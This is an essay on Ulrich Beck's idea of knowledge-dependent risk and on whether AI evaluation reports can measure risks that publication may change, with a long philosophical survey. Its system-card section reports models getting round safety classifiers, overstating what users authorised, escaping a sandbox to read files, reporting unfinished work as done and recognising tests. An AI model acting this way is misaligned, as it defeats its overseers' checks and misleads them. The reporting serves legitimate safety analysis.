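# Knowledge-dependent risks: whether evaluation reports can assess AI risks that depend on being recognised

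## Beck's question and AI evaluation reports

A knowledge-dependent risk is a risk whose detection, classification, size or measurement depends on what someone knows, believes or publishes about it. The idea goes back to the German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015). It matters for artificial intelligence because developers now test their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour and publish the results. Publication may affect how dangerous a model is, or how far anyone can trust its next test.

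Beck became famous with *Risk Society*, which was published in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and has since appeared in more than 25 languages. According to Rasborg (2021), in *Ulrich Beck*, its thesis is that the industrial society of the post-war decades had become a more complex and less certain "risk society". On Beck's account, the dangers that came to occupy politics were by-products of industry and science, such as radiation and pollution, unlike floods and failed harvests, which had always threatened people from outside. Beck also thought that a society changes itself by examining its own dangers.

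People can't see or taste radiation or the pesticide residue in a glass of water, so they learn of them from instruments and the experts who read them. Beck argued that many modern risks therefore exist at first only in the knowledge of them, so whoever studies and reports a risk helps to make it what it is. This seems to conflict with the fact that radiation harms people who have never heard of it, but whether it does depends largely on what "risk" means.

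### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not anyone knows about it. A risk is the possibility of harm from a hazard, together with the uncertainty about that harm and its severity. A hazard can carry almost no risk, although people use the two words almost interchangeably in everyday speech. For example, a live wartime bomb at the bottom of an ocean trench is a hazard, but nobody and nothing is close enough for it to harm.

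The opposite case, in which people believe there is a hazard but there is none, is odder. Builders digging in a city with a history of air raids strike a metal cylinder. They stop work, the police clear the street, and a disposal team uncovers an old boiler. Anyone on the street that morning would have said there was a risk, and would have been right to leave. Someone else might reply that there was only a reasonable but mistaken belief in one. Philosophers dispute whether risk exists apart from an assessor, and how much of Beck's claim holds depends partly on the answer.

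### How developers make and test a model

Most of the AI systems at issue are large language models, which are programs that produce text and, with the right tools attached, also write software, browse the web and operate computers. A developer makes one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well how a text continues. In post-training, the developer trains it further, on examples and on rewards for good responses, until it behaves as a useful assistant. The finished model is misaligned if it pursues goals or has habits that its developer did not intend, such as getting round a restriction to finish a task.

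In an AI evaluation, testers put such a model through a set of tasks or situations, record what it does, and score the record. An evaluation report contains the test results for a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards, and the writers' conclusions. The most common kind is the system card, which a developer publishes when it releases a model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a typical recent evaluation report, at more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with identical weights but different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted users. Newer versions followed on 9 November with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but the format of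 the reports is stable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through the newer card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and its main sections come in much the same order.

Even identifying what the testers examined takes some care. Anthropic saves "snapshots" of a model at various points in training, and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Most results in the card come from the final snapshots. The testers used Mythos to find out what the model can do at all, and Fable to find out what an ordinary user would encounter.

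### What a system card contains

Anthropic sorts its tests into seven areas, including the model's own welfare. For judging danger, these amount to three kinds of test and a verdict.

Tests of ability measure what a model can do when asked or allowed to. Anthropic sets thresholds in advance under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, and checks whether a model has crossed them. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. The evidence includes automated tests, such as a task in designing RNA sequences, and trials with people.

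The trial results need a lot of interpretation before they can be compared with a threshold. In the trials of the newer Mythos 5.2, from which Mowshowitz quotes, participants worked on a scientific problem for up to 16 hours with the model's help, and graders scored their reports. Of the 16 people given a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. It takes judgement to decide whether saving weeks of work but producing a poor report amounts to replacing an expert.

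Behavioural tests measure what the model tends to do when it has a choice. In an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on misaligned behaviour overall than Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, but better than its direct predecessor, Mythos 5. It went along with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was more willing to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. But it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to report unfinished work as done. This part of the card also draws on real use. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content, and sometimes overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off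 environment it was supposed to stay in, to read files outside it.

Safeguard tests examine the protections meant to stop people from misusing a capable model. Testers try to get past them with "jailbreaks", prompts written to make a model give help that it should refuse. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and acknowledged that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, includes comparable figures, among them one for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks, up from a previous rate of 96.23%.

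The final step is a conclusion about risk, which is the company's own judgement based on the test results. One test in Anthropic's card measured how well the model could run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of danger. Anthropic nevertheless classed the result as inconclusive, because the test no longer separates strong models from stronger ones and because the campaign's targets were simulated. Those grounds are reasonable, but a different company might have reached the opposite conclusion from the same score. Mowshowitz calls such assessments "a function of vibes", though he grants that they lead to good decisions most of the time, and asks Anthropic to state what higher score would have crossed the CB-2 threshold.

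For misalignment, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". The stated reason was greater uncertainty, after the company had disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour during cybersecurity tests. A separate document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, gives the long argument for the rating, built from eight numbered claims. The new information primarily changed Anthropic's estimate of the risk, as a second scan can change a doctor's prognosis without changing the disease. Beck's claim is interesting only if knowledge sometimes changes the risk itself.

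### Who writes the reports and who reads them

Developers write the system cards for their own models, and Anthropic states that it ran most of the tests in-house. Outside organisations run some of the others. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, examined Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's rating of that risk as low. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes alignment tests by the British government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models.

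The first readers of an evaluation report are inside the company, where the findings inform the decision to launch. The findings can also require the company to limit its own use of the model. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines such a model as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the company's rules, Astra's abilities called for safeguards even on internal use, and OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that did not yet comply.

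Regulators also have an interest. Anthropic engages outside testers under a compliance framework that addresses a California transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent researchers check individual conclusions, as MCNAIR did with the chemical and biological verdict on Mythos 5.1. Journalists mostly want the ratings. EconoTimes reported them in a short news item, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the day after OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

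AI models can also read these reports. Anthropic's card has a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment", in which a Claude model comments on an account of how well Claude behaves. Anthropic also trains its models partly on publicly available text from the internet, up to June 2026 for Fable and Mythos 5.1, and this can include system cards published on a public website. A later model's pretraining data may therefore include descriptions of how earlier models misbehaved and how people tested them.

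### A subject that may not stay the same

When an inspector reports the width of a crack in a bridge, the report doesn't change the crack. The council may close the bridge in response, which lowers the risk to drivers, but that doesn't make the measurement wrong. Readers of ordinary technical reports assume, without thinking about it, that reporting on a subject doesn't change it.

The assumption is less safe with AI models, and the developers' own documents suggest that they know it. In April 2026 Anthropic cut passages from the public version of its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in some cases because it expected the full text to increase the risk of misuse. In the August risk report, Anthropic raises a different concern, about the model itself. It lists as one limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested,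 may be more prevalent than the company believes. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good score is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. OpenAI revised the Astra card six days after publication to expand on much the same point, explaining that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh it together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

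These precautions and caveats do not establish how large either effect is, but they make Beck's question a practical one. In what sense does an AI risk depend on knowledge of that risk, and can an evaluation report assess a risk that the report may change? "Depends" could mean any of four things here, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

- *Dependence for detection*: the hazard is there already, but only instruments or tests reveal it.
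- *Dependence by classification*: something counts as a risk only once an institution has classed it as one.
- *Causal dependence*: knowledge of a hazard changes how likely or how severe the harm is.
- *Dependence in measurement*: the act of testing changes the very behaviour that the testers want to measure.

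## What Beck wrote about risk and knowledge

Beck did not separate these four kinds of dependence, and a single paragraph of his early work can contain several of them. His style also makes him hard to interpret. In the preface to *Risk Society*, the English translation of his 1986 book, Beck (1992) warns that he is offering social theory "without any methodological safeguards", and that some of it may have come out "shrill, overly ironic or rash". One striking sentence is therefore poor evidence of what he believed, and it helps to read the famous sentences together with the plainer ones nearby.

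### Risks that exist only in knowledge

Beck makes his boldest statement about knowledge early in the first chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*. By "risks" he means above all radioactivity, along with toxins and pollutants in air, water and food. These do lasting harm, are mostly invisible, and can be linked to the harm only through a causal interpretation. He therefore concludes that they "initially only exist in terms of the (scientific or anti-scientific) knowledge about them". This means people can magnify or play down such risks, which gives power to the journalists, scientists and lawyers who define them.

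Taken literally, the conclusion doesn't follow, since something that nobody can see may still be there. A page earlier, however, Beck had defined risk differently, as a systematic way of dealing with the hazards that modernisation produces, and people can only deal systematically with a hazard they know about. Nobody could have drawn up radiation limits or plans for evacuating people from radioactive areas before anyone had heard of radioactivity. The famous sentence is trivially true if "risk" means a way of dealing with hazards and false if it means the hazards themselves, and Beck moves between the two meanings without telling the reader.

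The rest of the chapter better fits a more modest reading, in which people need science to detect the newer hazards, which may have existed all along. Beck writes that these hazards need the "sensory organs" of science (theories, experiments and measuring instruments) before anyone can see them or interpret them as hazards. He contrasts them with the filth of earlier cities. Sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century reportedly choked on the fumes before they could drown, and people could tell that the river was foul without a chemist's help.

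Lead found in children's blood becomes a risk in Beck's sense only when someone attributes it to a cause and takes a view on how much is too much, which no measurement can settle. He imagines a woman in suburban Munich nursing her three-month-old son. The pesticide in her milk connects her with the chemical industry, and with farmers whom European rules push into intensive production, but only once someone has traced the connection.

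Beck's best example of this is dying forests. As long as people blamed bark beetles, squirrels or the local forestry office, the problem was bad forestry or greedy animals. Once they blamed industrial pollution, it became a risk of modernisation, and car makers and power companies had to answer for it. The trees were dying either way, but the new explanation changed what kind of problem people took the damage to be and which remedies were possible. Beck adds that these social effects do not depend on whether the causal claim is scientifically valid, since a company that the public wrongly blames will also lose sales.

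Beck also gives an example of a report that hides a hazard through its choice of statistic. In 1985, a German council of environmental experts wrote that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous on average. Beck compares this to two men who have two apples. One man eats both, so on average they have eaten one each. The council did mention, in its next sentence, dangerous concentrations in children living near industrial plants. Beck's complaint makes sense only if those children are in danger whatever the average is, and whether or not a report mentions them.

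In the same chapter, Beck writes that risks are "both real and unreal", where "unreal" means that the harm lies in the future. His example is nitrates from fertiliser. The council had found that they had barely reached the deep groundwater, if at all, because the subsoil was breaking most of them down. Nobody knew how this happened or how long it would continue, and the contamination might arrive years or decades later. The nitrate was already in the ground, but it had not yet spoiled the drinking water.

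Expectations of this kind affect what people do now. In an example that does not involve toxins, Beck writes that when mathematical models project bottlenecks in the labour market, the projections directly influence people's choices in education. He does not ask whether those choices then make the projections wrong.

### What knowledge does not change

Elsewhere in the book Beck is a plain realist. In the second chapter he describes hazards that people know only through chemical formulas and medical diagnoses, and remarks, "This constitution of knowledge does not make them any less hazardous, of course." The "of course" suggests that he did not expect anyone to disagree.

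He had made a similar point about poverty, that people who are short of food or work tend to ignore hazards they can't see. According to Beck, need then suppresses "only the perception, not their reality or their effects", and the risks people deny grow fastest. He quotes reports from the magazine *Der Spiegel* on pesticides in poor countries. In Sri Lanka, people spread DDT with their bare hands until they were white with powder. In Trinidad, where 120 pesticide deaths were reported, a farmer thought that anyone who didn't feel sick after spraying hadn't sprayed enough. This is causal dependence, since what the farmers believed affected how much poison they took in, but here a lack of knowledge made the danger worse.

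Beck also gives an example from Germany. He says the authorities kept no records on entire families of chemicals, out of concern for the economic consequences. He writes that these chemicals "do not exist legally" and that manufacturers could therefore circulate them freely. A laboratory could easily have found them, but the law did not class them as a risk, so more of them presumably reached people. Beck mentions this in a single sentence, but it is one of the clearer cases in the book of a label, or the lack of one, changing the size of a danger.

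### DDT in the tea

In the book's longest example, Beck compares workers who lose their jobs with people who learn that there is DDT in their daily tea and formaldehyde in their cake. The workers know at once what has happened, but the tea drinkers depend on strangers to find out whether the pesticide is there, in what dose, and whether that dose does any harm. Beck sums up the contrast by reversing Karl Marx's claim that being determines consciousness. He writes that this claim holds for class positions, while in risk positions "consciousness (knowledge) determines being".

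Suppose that a woman has drunk the same brand of tea for ten years. A laboratory then measures DDT in it, and toxicologists conclude that the dose is harmful. The tea contained the same amount of DDT last year, when nobody had looked, and that amount had the same effect on a body. Beck writes that the extent and even the symptoms of people's endangerment are "fundamentally dependent on external knowledge". That is right about what the woman can find out, but wrong about what the DDT has been doing to her.

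The finding also has consequences. She stops drinking the tea, or keeps drinking it and worries, and the importer loses customers. In Beck's view, decisions about such findings are never purely scientific, because they also settle who counts as a victim, who is responsible, what the authorities must do and who can claim compensation. He imagines a binding official ruling that DDT or formaldehyde is dangerous at the concentrations found in ordinary products. Such a ruling would be "the equivalent of a catastrophe", because the substances are everywhere. It would not add any poison to people's bodies, but it would cause a political and economic catastrophe on top of whatever harm the substances were already doing.

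Beck sees that this puts pressure on the people who assess risks. Admitting that a safety limit for pesticides was set wrongly ought to be normal in science, but he argues that the admission would be so disruptive that institutions have to prevent it "for that reason alone". The expected consequences of a finding can thus influence whether anybody announces it, and a reader who sees an unchanged limit can't tell whether it was kept because the evidence supports it or because revising it would be too disruptive.

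Beck then makes what sounds like a much stronger claim, that each major decision by risk researchers makes the level of toxins in the population's blood shoot up or plunge. He qualifies this with "so to speak" and adds that it holds only if one "short-circuits the entire division of labor". With the division of labour included, a committee lowers the limit for DDT, a ministry enforces the new limit, growers switch to something else, and the next harvest contains less DDT, so tea drinkers eventually take in less. If any of these people fails to act, the decision changes nothing in anyone's blood. The level of toxins therefore does depend causally on the decision, but only through other people's actions and only for tea that nobody has drunk yet.

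### Perceptions and risks as "one and the same"

The tea example is fairly easy to sort out, but a sentence about a page later is harder. Beck argues that the hidden phase of industrial hazards is ending, because people can now see dying forests and foam on the rivers, and read about them in the press. He finds it unclear "whether it is the risks that have intensified, or our view of them", and adds that the two strengthen each other. He concludes that because risks of this kind exist in knowledge, a risk and people's perception of it are "one and the same".

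Beck's claim that risk and perception are identical can't be right as it stands. He says they strengthen each other, which they could do only if they were two different things. He had also just wondered which of them had grown, and that would make no sense if they were identical.

The argument that follows the sentence makes it easier to understand. Beck attacks a division of roles in which science "determines" risks and the population merely "perceives" them, which lets officials attribute any public disagreement to ignorance. He objects that experts' statements about risk also contain judgements about what people should have to accept, a question on which engineers have no special authority. On this reading, he means that experts have perceptions too, and that nobody's view of risk is free of values.

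In their introduction to the English edition of *Risk Society*, the sociologists Scott Lash and Brian Wynne describe a case that supports Beck. British farm workers claimed that herbicides were making them ill. A government advisory committee, composed largely of toxicologists, reviewed the scientific literature and found no risk. After further objections, it again found no risk, provided that people made and used the herbicides correctly. The committee knew the chemistry, but the workers knew that on farms instructions got lost, protective clothing was often inadequate, and people sprayed in bad weather because the job had to get done.

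The case also shows why the identity claim goes too far. The committee could be mistaken about whether the herbicide was harming the workers, because the answer depended on what was happening in their bodies. Beck's own history of the subject also assumes that people can be mistaken about a risk. He says that today's knowledge of industrial risks won acceptance only against bitter resistance from scientists who believed in progress. Those scientists could have been wrong only if the risk was distinct from their perception of it.

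Beck (1987) was more careful in *Die Entmündigung der Sinne* (roughly, "The Disempowerment of the Senses"), an essay on the Chernobyl fallout that reached West Germany. He writes that nobody would have noticed anything if the weather services had failed, the media had kept silent and the experts had not quarrelled. He argues that people have no awareness of danger without knowledge prepared for them by institutions, but immediately adds that this does not mean there is no danger.

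Beck then distinguishes the objective danger, the picture of it that institutions construct, and the everyday knowledge of ordinary people, which always reaches them at fourth hand. He writes that these three vary independently of one another. If so, they can't be the same thing, and the essay in effect corrects the sentence from the book. Beck took a firmer position the next year. Krohn and Krücken, two German sociologists, quote him in *Risiko als Konstruktion und Wirklichkeit* as rejecting a "cultural relativism of danger", and they count him among the objectivists about risk.

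In the essay, Beck also shows that belief can have economic effects without any change in the danger. He observes that lettuce people only think is contaminated is as worthless to the grocer as lettuce that is contaminated. Meanwhile, the makers of Geiger counters, powdered milk and frozen food do good business. These real gains and losses would occur even if the lettuce were clean.

### Relations of definition

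If institutions construct the public picture of a danger, it matters who runs them and by what rules. Beck uses the term "relations of definition" for the rules, institutions and capabilities that determine how a society identifies its risks. He modelled the phrase on Marx's "relations of production", which covers such things as who owns a factory and who has to work in it. *World at Risk*, a paper based on a lecture Beck gave in Seoul in 2008, divides relations of definition into four groups of questions.

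- Who determines how hazardous a product is, and who bears the responsibility: the people who produce the risk, those who benefit from it or those it may harm?
- What do people know about the causes, who lays down when a cause counts as established, and who has the right to demand information from whom?
- What counts as proof, when all the knowledge is contested and probabilistic?
- Who decides on compensation, and how much say do the people worst affected have in writing new rules?

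The standard of proof can decide by itself whether something counts as safe. *Living in the world risk society* (Beck, 2006), a public lecture at the London School of Economics, contrasts laissez-faire, under which a thing is safe until somebody proves it dangerous, with precaution, under which nothing is safe until somebody proves it harmless. Suppose that two countries have the same inconclusive studies of a new food additive. The laissez-faire country would classify it as safe and allow its sale, while the precautionary country would do neither, so the classification would affect what people eat.

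Beck calls the definition of risk "a power game", in which powerful actors minimise risks for themselves and maximise them for others. This could mean that a company gets its emissions classed as harmless without making the air any cleaner, or that it moves the plant abroad, so that different people breathe the emissions. In the Seoul lecture Beck clearly means the second as well, since he speaks of countries exporting danger to places whose elites see an opportunity in it, or leaving it to unborn generations. He wants readers to understand relations of definition "in a constructivist sense". That seems right for classification, but a rule that decides where toxic waste goes doesn't change how toxic the waste is.

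### Risk as the anticipation of catastrophe

In the 2006 lecture Beck also changed what he meant by "risk", from hazards such as radioactivity and toxins to the anticipation of a catastrophe. He says risks are always "becoming real", a phrase he credits to the sociologist Joost van Loon. Once a terrorist attack happens, it is a catastrophe, and the risk is now the next attack that people expect. Without images, symbols and mass media, he says, "risks are nothing at all". It is therefore irrelevant to him whether the world is objectively safer than it used to be. If people expect disaster, they will feel compelled to act.

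This makes the 1986 claim true by definition. Nobody can anticipate a disaster without thinking of one, so every risk depends on what somebody knows or believes. An example from the same lecture shows the drawback of the new definition. The chemists Rowland and Molina proposed in 1974 that CFCs, a group of cooling agents, destroy the ozone layer. CFCs had been around for about forty-five years by then, and nobody had anticipated a catastrophe. On the new definition there had therefore been no risk, although the gases were already escaping into the air. Most people would rather say that there was a risk nobody knew about. Beck still needs a word for this, and he tends to use "danger". He says, for instance, that a government that takes refuge in not knowing about climate change increases the danger of a climate catastrophe.

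The new definition suits terrorism better than chemistry, because terrorists and governments react to each other's expectations, whereas DDT doesn't react to people's fears. Beck says that the United States and its allies fought the Iraq War at least partly to prevent terrorists from obtaining weapons of mass destruction, without being able to know whether terrorists would obtain them. In his 2009 essay *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, he adds that the war produced the spread of terrorist violence that it was supposed to prevent. If he is right, the response to an anticipated danger helped to create an actual one. This causal dependence is much stronger than in the case of the tea, but he asserts it in a few lines and offers no evidence that would separate the war's effects from those of other causes.

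The 2009 essay contains his most extreme wording. "There is no ontology of risk", Beck writes, and risks "do not exist independently, like things". But one page earlier, he mocks the idea that a problem goes away if nobody mentions it. He takes the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to hold that what society can't control is not real, and retorts, "Silence decontaminates!" The two remarks are consistent if "risk" now means a conflict between those who take a decision and those who have to live with its side effects. Contamination can exist without anyone knowing about it, but such a conflict needs people who know about it, or at least someone who objects.

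Beck also argues that the more a risk escapes scientific calculation, the more influence perception has, and the more the line between real and perceived risk blurs. Risks therefore depend on perception to different degrees. A laboratory can measure the DDT in tea to a known accuracy, but nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack in that way. He also distinguishes hazards by what they act on. Environmental damage is physical first and acquires social importance "from outside", whereas a financial crisis directly affects a social arrangement, the guarantee that debtors can pay.

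### The digital freedom risk

The main examples in Beck's 1986 argument are physical: radioactivity, pesticides, lead, nitrates and smog. He came closest to describing a hazard created by information technology in *The Digital Freedom Risk*, a 2013 essay on surveillance. Edward Snowden, who had worked for American intelligence, had just revealed how the US National Security Agency was monitoring digital communications. Beck worries that states working with technology companies could gain complete control over everyone's information. He writes that the loss of freedom "does not hurt", and that this catastrophe, which would involve no disease or flood, would not be "physical and real in space and time".

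The reactor accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima set off public debates about nuclear power, but global surveillance involved no such accident. Beck wrote that the catastrophe would "normally happen without anyone noticing", and people had heard of it only because one man decided to tell them. In an interview the following year, EUROPP's *Five minutes with Ulrich Beck* (2014), he warned that people might not recognise they were living under global surveillance until it was too late.

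The agency was collecting the data before Snowden's disclosures, and people's ignorance did not protect them, so this case is closer to the opposite of a risk that exists only in knowledge. By Beck's account, the control also works better the less people notice it. He writes that the "true catastrophe" is that the catastrophe becomes invisible as the control approaches perfection, and that making it visible is enough to provoke resistance. The essay therefore describes an extreme form of dependence for detection, since detection relied on a single person. It also describes causal dependence, because publicity makes the harm less likely.

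Beck was not confident that the publicity would last. The democratic state, the obvious protector of citizens' freedom, was the one watching them, so relying on it would be "like asking the fox to look after the chickens". Other risks, especially terrorism, competed for the same attention. Beck does not discuss whether disclosure could also take away some of people's freedom, since those who learn that someone is reading their messages may become careful about what they write.

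Beck never quite says that information can create a hazard. He comes closest in the 1987 essay on fallout, where he writes of the "Herstellung von Wirklichkeit", the making of reality, through the way governments shape and release information. Officials could raise a limit and so make a higher level of contamination normal without reducing the contamination. In 1986 Beck described the risk society as also a "science, media and information society", by which he meant that power was passing to those who produce definitions of risk. In the 2006 lecture he includes "symbolic and informational" risks in a long list but does not explain them. He also mentions artificial intelligence in passing, together with genetic modification and communications technology, as something that could give individuals the means of war.

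The claim that publishing an account of a hazard can create or enlarge the hazard is therefore an interpretation of Beck. It is a natural interpretation of the surveillance essay, but the hazard in that essay came from collecting information in secret, and publication was the remedy.

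## Whether a risk can exist before anyone recognises it

Beck wrote that a risk and people's perception of it are the same thing, which would mean that no risk can exist before somebody perceives it. Campbell and Currie (2006) attack this claim in *Against Beck*, as part of a general defence of risk analysis, the practice of estimating how likely harms are and how bad they would be. They call Beck's criticisms of the practice "groundless" and his understanding of risk "badly flawed".

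### The argument from error

In *On the critique of Beck's view on risk and risk analysis* (2012), the Norwegian risk scientist Terje Aven identifies the premises that Beck's critics rely on: risk is a function of probability and harm, it really exists, and people can be wrong about it. Their argument against Beck follows from these premises in four steps.

1. The size of a risk depends on how probable a harm is and how bad it would be.
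2. People can be wrong about either of these.
3. A person's perception of a risk can therefore differ from the risk.
4. Nothing can differ from itself, so the risk and the perception are two things.

Suppose a family pitches a tent in a dry riverbed under a blue sky. A storm has broken over the mountains thirty kilometres away, and the water will reach the tent at about three in the morning. Most people would say that the family is running a serious risk without knowing it, which would be a contradiction if risk were the same thing as the perception of risk.

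Beck himself relies on the second step. In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, he argues that traces of poison may be insignificant in any one product but still add up in people who breathe, drink and eat them from many sources. He is in effect saying that the authorities have got a risk wrong.

Equating a risk with the perception of that risk also leads to an infinite regress. If the risk of a flood is the perception of that risk, then what is perceived must be another perception, and so on, and the series never reaches an actual flood.

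A defender of Beck could say that a risk is whatever a society, rather than an individual, recognises as one. The campers can then be wrong about the risk, because the park rangers know about flash floods and the campers don't. The four steps don't refute this version, since people can be wrong even about things that exist only because of what people believe.

### Being wrong about money

Money is the standard example. Paper £20 notes stopped being legal tender in Britain at the end of September 2022. A man who finds one in a coat pocket a year later may wrongly think he can buy lunch with it. The paper is the same, but its status changed because the Bank of England withdrew the notes and everyone else accepted this.

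The American philosopher John Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), explains such cases by separating two senses of "objective". A thing exists objectively if it would exist whatever anyone thought, as a mountain would. A statement is objective if its truth doesn't depend on the attitudes of the person making it. Money exists only because of what people think, but statements about it can still be objective. "This note is no longer legal tender" can be objectively true, even though its truth depends on human agreements. The same holds for the statement that a country's law classes some chemical as hazardous, which is true because of human decisions but which anyone can check.

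So the fact that one person can be wrong about a risk doesn't prove that the risk is independent of what people think. A better test is whether everybody could be wrong at once. If every shopkeeper, customer and bank official took the old notes to be money, they would be money. But before 1974 nobody suspected that CFCs could harm the ozone layer, and they were just as able to harm it. If everybody could be wrong at once, the argument from error does show that hazards and the damage they do are independent of what people think. Whether it shows the same for risk depends on probability, the other component of risk.

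### Being wrong about a probability

Some probabilities are close to plain facts. In a podcast from the University of Stavanger, Aven puts the risk of commercial flying at about 0.1 to 0.5 deaths per million flights, based on a lot of data. An assessor who estimated fifty would be wrong. Risk scientists often call this "objective risk", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the notion as fairly unproblematic in principle, unlike "subjective risk".

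A single flood on a single night has no such frequency. The family, if asked, might put the chance at one in a thousand, while a ranger who has seen the weather radar puts it at 70%. Somebody who knew everything about the storm, the soil and the shape of the valley could say whether the water would come, and wouldn't need a probability. All of them could be reasoning well from what they know. If a probability is a degree of belief that fits someone's information, the ranger's figure is better informed than the family's, but there is no true figure that both are trying to estimate.

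Aven thinks views of this kind leave Campbell and Currie's premises open to challenge. He concludes that the case against Beck is "still strong and relevant" but needs nuance, including on the distinction between belief and truth, and that a generous reading of a few of Beck's theses gives him some support. That seems about right, though the concession is smaller than it sounds, because it makes only the number depend on an assessor, not whether the river floods.

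Beck's own remarks about probability are harder to defend, and Campbell and Currie accuse him of misunderstanding and distorting the idea. He writes that actual accidents cannot, strictly speaking, refute a forecast of safety. One accident is compatible with almost any estimate. Suppose, however, that engineers put the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that 400 reactors are running. They should expect an average of one accident every 25 years. If three happened in a decade, either the estimate was wrong or something had occurred that had a probability of less than 1% under that estimate. Nobody should go on believing the estimate after that, even though the accidents would not strictly refute it.

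Campbell and Currie also say that Beck doesn't understand some of the basics of insurance. He wrote that nuclear plants are "not privately insured or insurable". Pools of private insurers do cover them up to a limit, so his point holds only for the part of a loss above that limit.

### What the word refers to

Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists the most common technical meanings of "risk", and whether a risk can exist unrecognised depends on which one is meant. In a school with asbestos in its ceilings, the "risk" might be the cancer that a pupil may get, or the asbestos that would cause it, and both can exist without anyone knowing about them. It might also be the probability of the cancer, or the statistically expected number of cases, and then the difficulty about probabilities returns. Finally, a decision is made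 "under risk" when the person or body making it knows the probabilities, as when a council reads a survey that gives figures and leaves the ceilings alone. This is the only sense in which a risk cannot exist before someone recognises it.

The American sociologist Eugene Rosa wanted a definition under which risk exists whether or not anyone recognises it. *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk* (Rosa, 1998) sets out a framework called "Reconstructed Realism", which starts from realism and is meant to accommodate the best features of rival views. Rosa defines risk as a situation or event in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. The family in the riverbed is therefore at risk even while they are asleep.

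Aven and Renn (2009), in *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, object that if risk is a state of the world, nobody can judge whether it is high or low, or compare two options. A tent in the middle of the riverbed and a tent on the bank a metre above it both put lives at stake with an uncertain outcome, and Rosa's definition gives no way to tell which is worse. They propose defining risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity with respect to something that humans value.

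Rosa's fair reply is that defining a thing and measuring it are separate tasks. People had body temperatures before they had thermometers. Aven nearly grants this in the podcast, where he says that on Rosa's view risk is not a social construction, although any assessment of its magnitude is. He points out that even with the flight statistics, someone has to judge that the data are relevant.

A more awkward question for Rosa is who has to be uncertain about the outcome. If it is people, then his definition depends on what people know after all, which brings it much closer to Aven and Renn's.

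Neither definition supports Beck much, however. Uncertainty requires someone not to know something, and people can be ignorant without noticing it. The family doesn't know what will happen that night and hasn't thought about it. The makers of CFCs in 1950 didn't know what the gases would do in the upper atmosphere, and the consequences were severe. Unless "uncertainty" means conscious doubt, both cases are risks on Aven and Renn's definition as well as on Rosa's. Defining risk by uncertainty makes it depend on a lack of knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of what Beck claimed.

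### Luhmann on risk and danger

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann instead calls a possible loss a risk if people attribute it to a decision, and a danger if they attribute it to something outside. The same loss can therefore be both. Suppose the flood comes from a dam whose engineer has opened the gates to protect the structure. The engineer is taking a risk with whoever may be downstream, but to the family, who had no say in the decision, the flood is a danger.

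Knowledge turns dangers into risks because it gives people something to decide. Luhmann's example is the umbrella. Before umbrellas existed, getting wet in the rain was a danger. Now a person who leaves the umbrella at home takes the risk of getting wet. Similarly, once a ranger has warned the family, staying in the riverbed is their decision, so the flood becomes a risk they take.

Beck's claim about knowledge is largely true in Luhmann's vocabulary, because Luhmann uses "risk" only for possible losses that people trace to decisions. There is no risk in this sense until someone, not necessarily the victim, sees a decision behind the possible loss. But the hazard is the same whether it is called a risk or a danger, and Luhmann did not think otherwise. He never denied that a world exists independently of observers, only that anyone could describe it except as an observer, so Beck's jibe that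 for him silence "decontaminates" was unfair.

The distinction is still useful for working out who is responsible. A developer exposes the public to a danger if it releases a model without knowing that the model can help someone make a weapon. If its own tests have shown this and it still releases the model without safeguards, it has decided to take a known risk with other people's lives.

### Whether Beck can have it both ways

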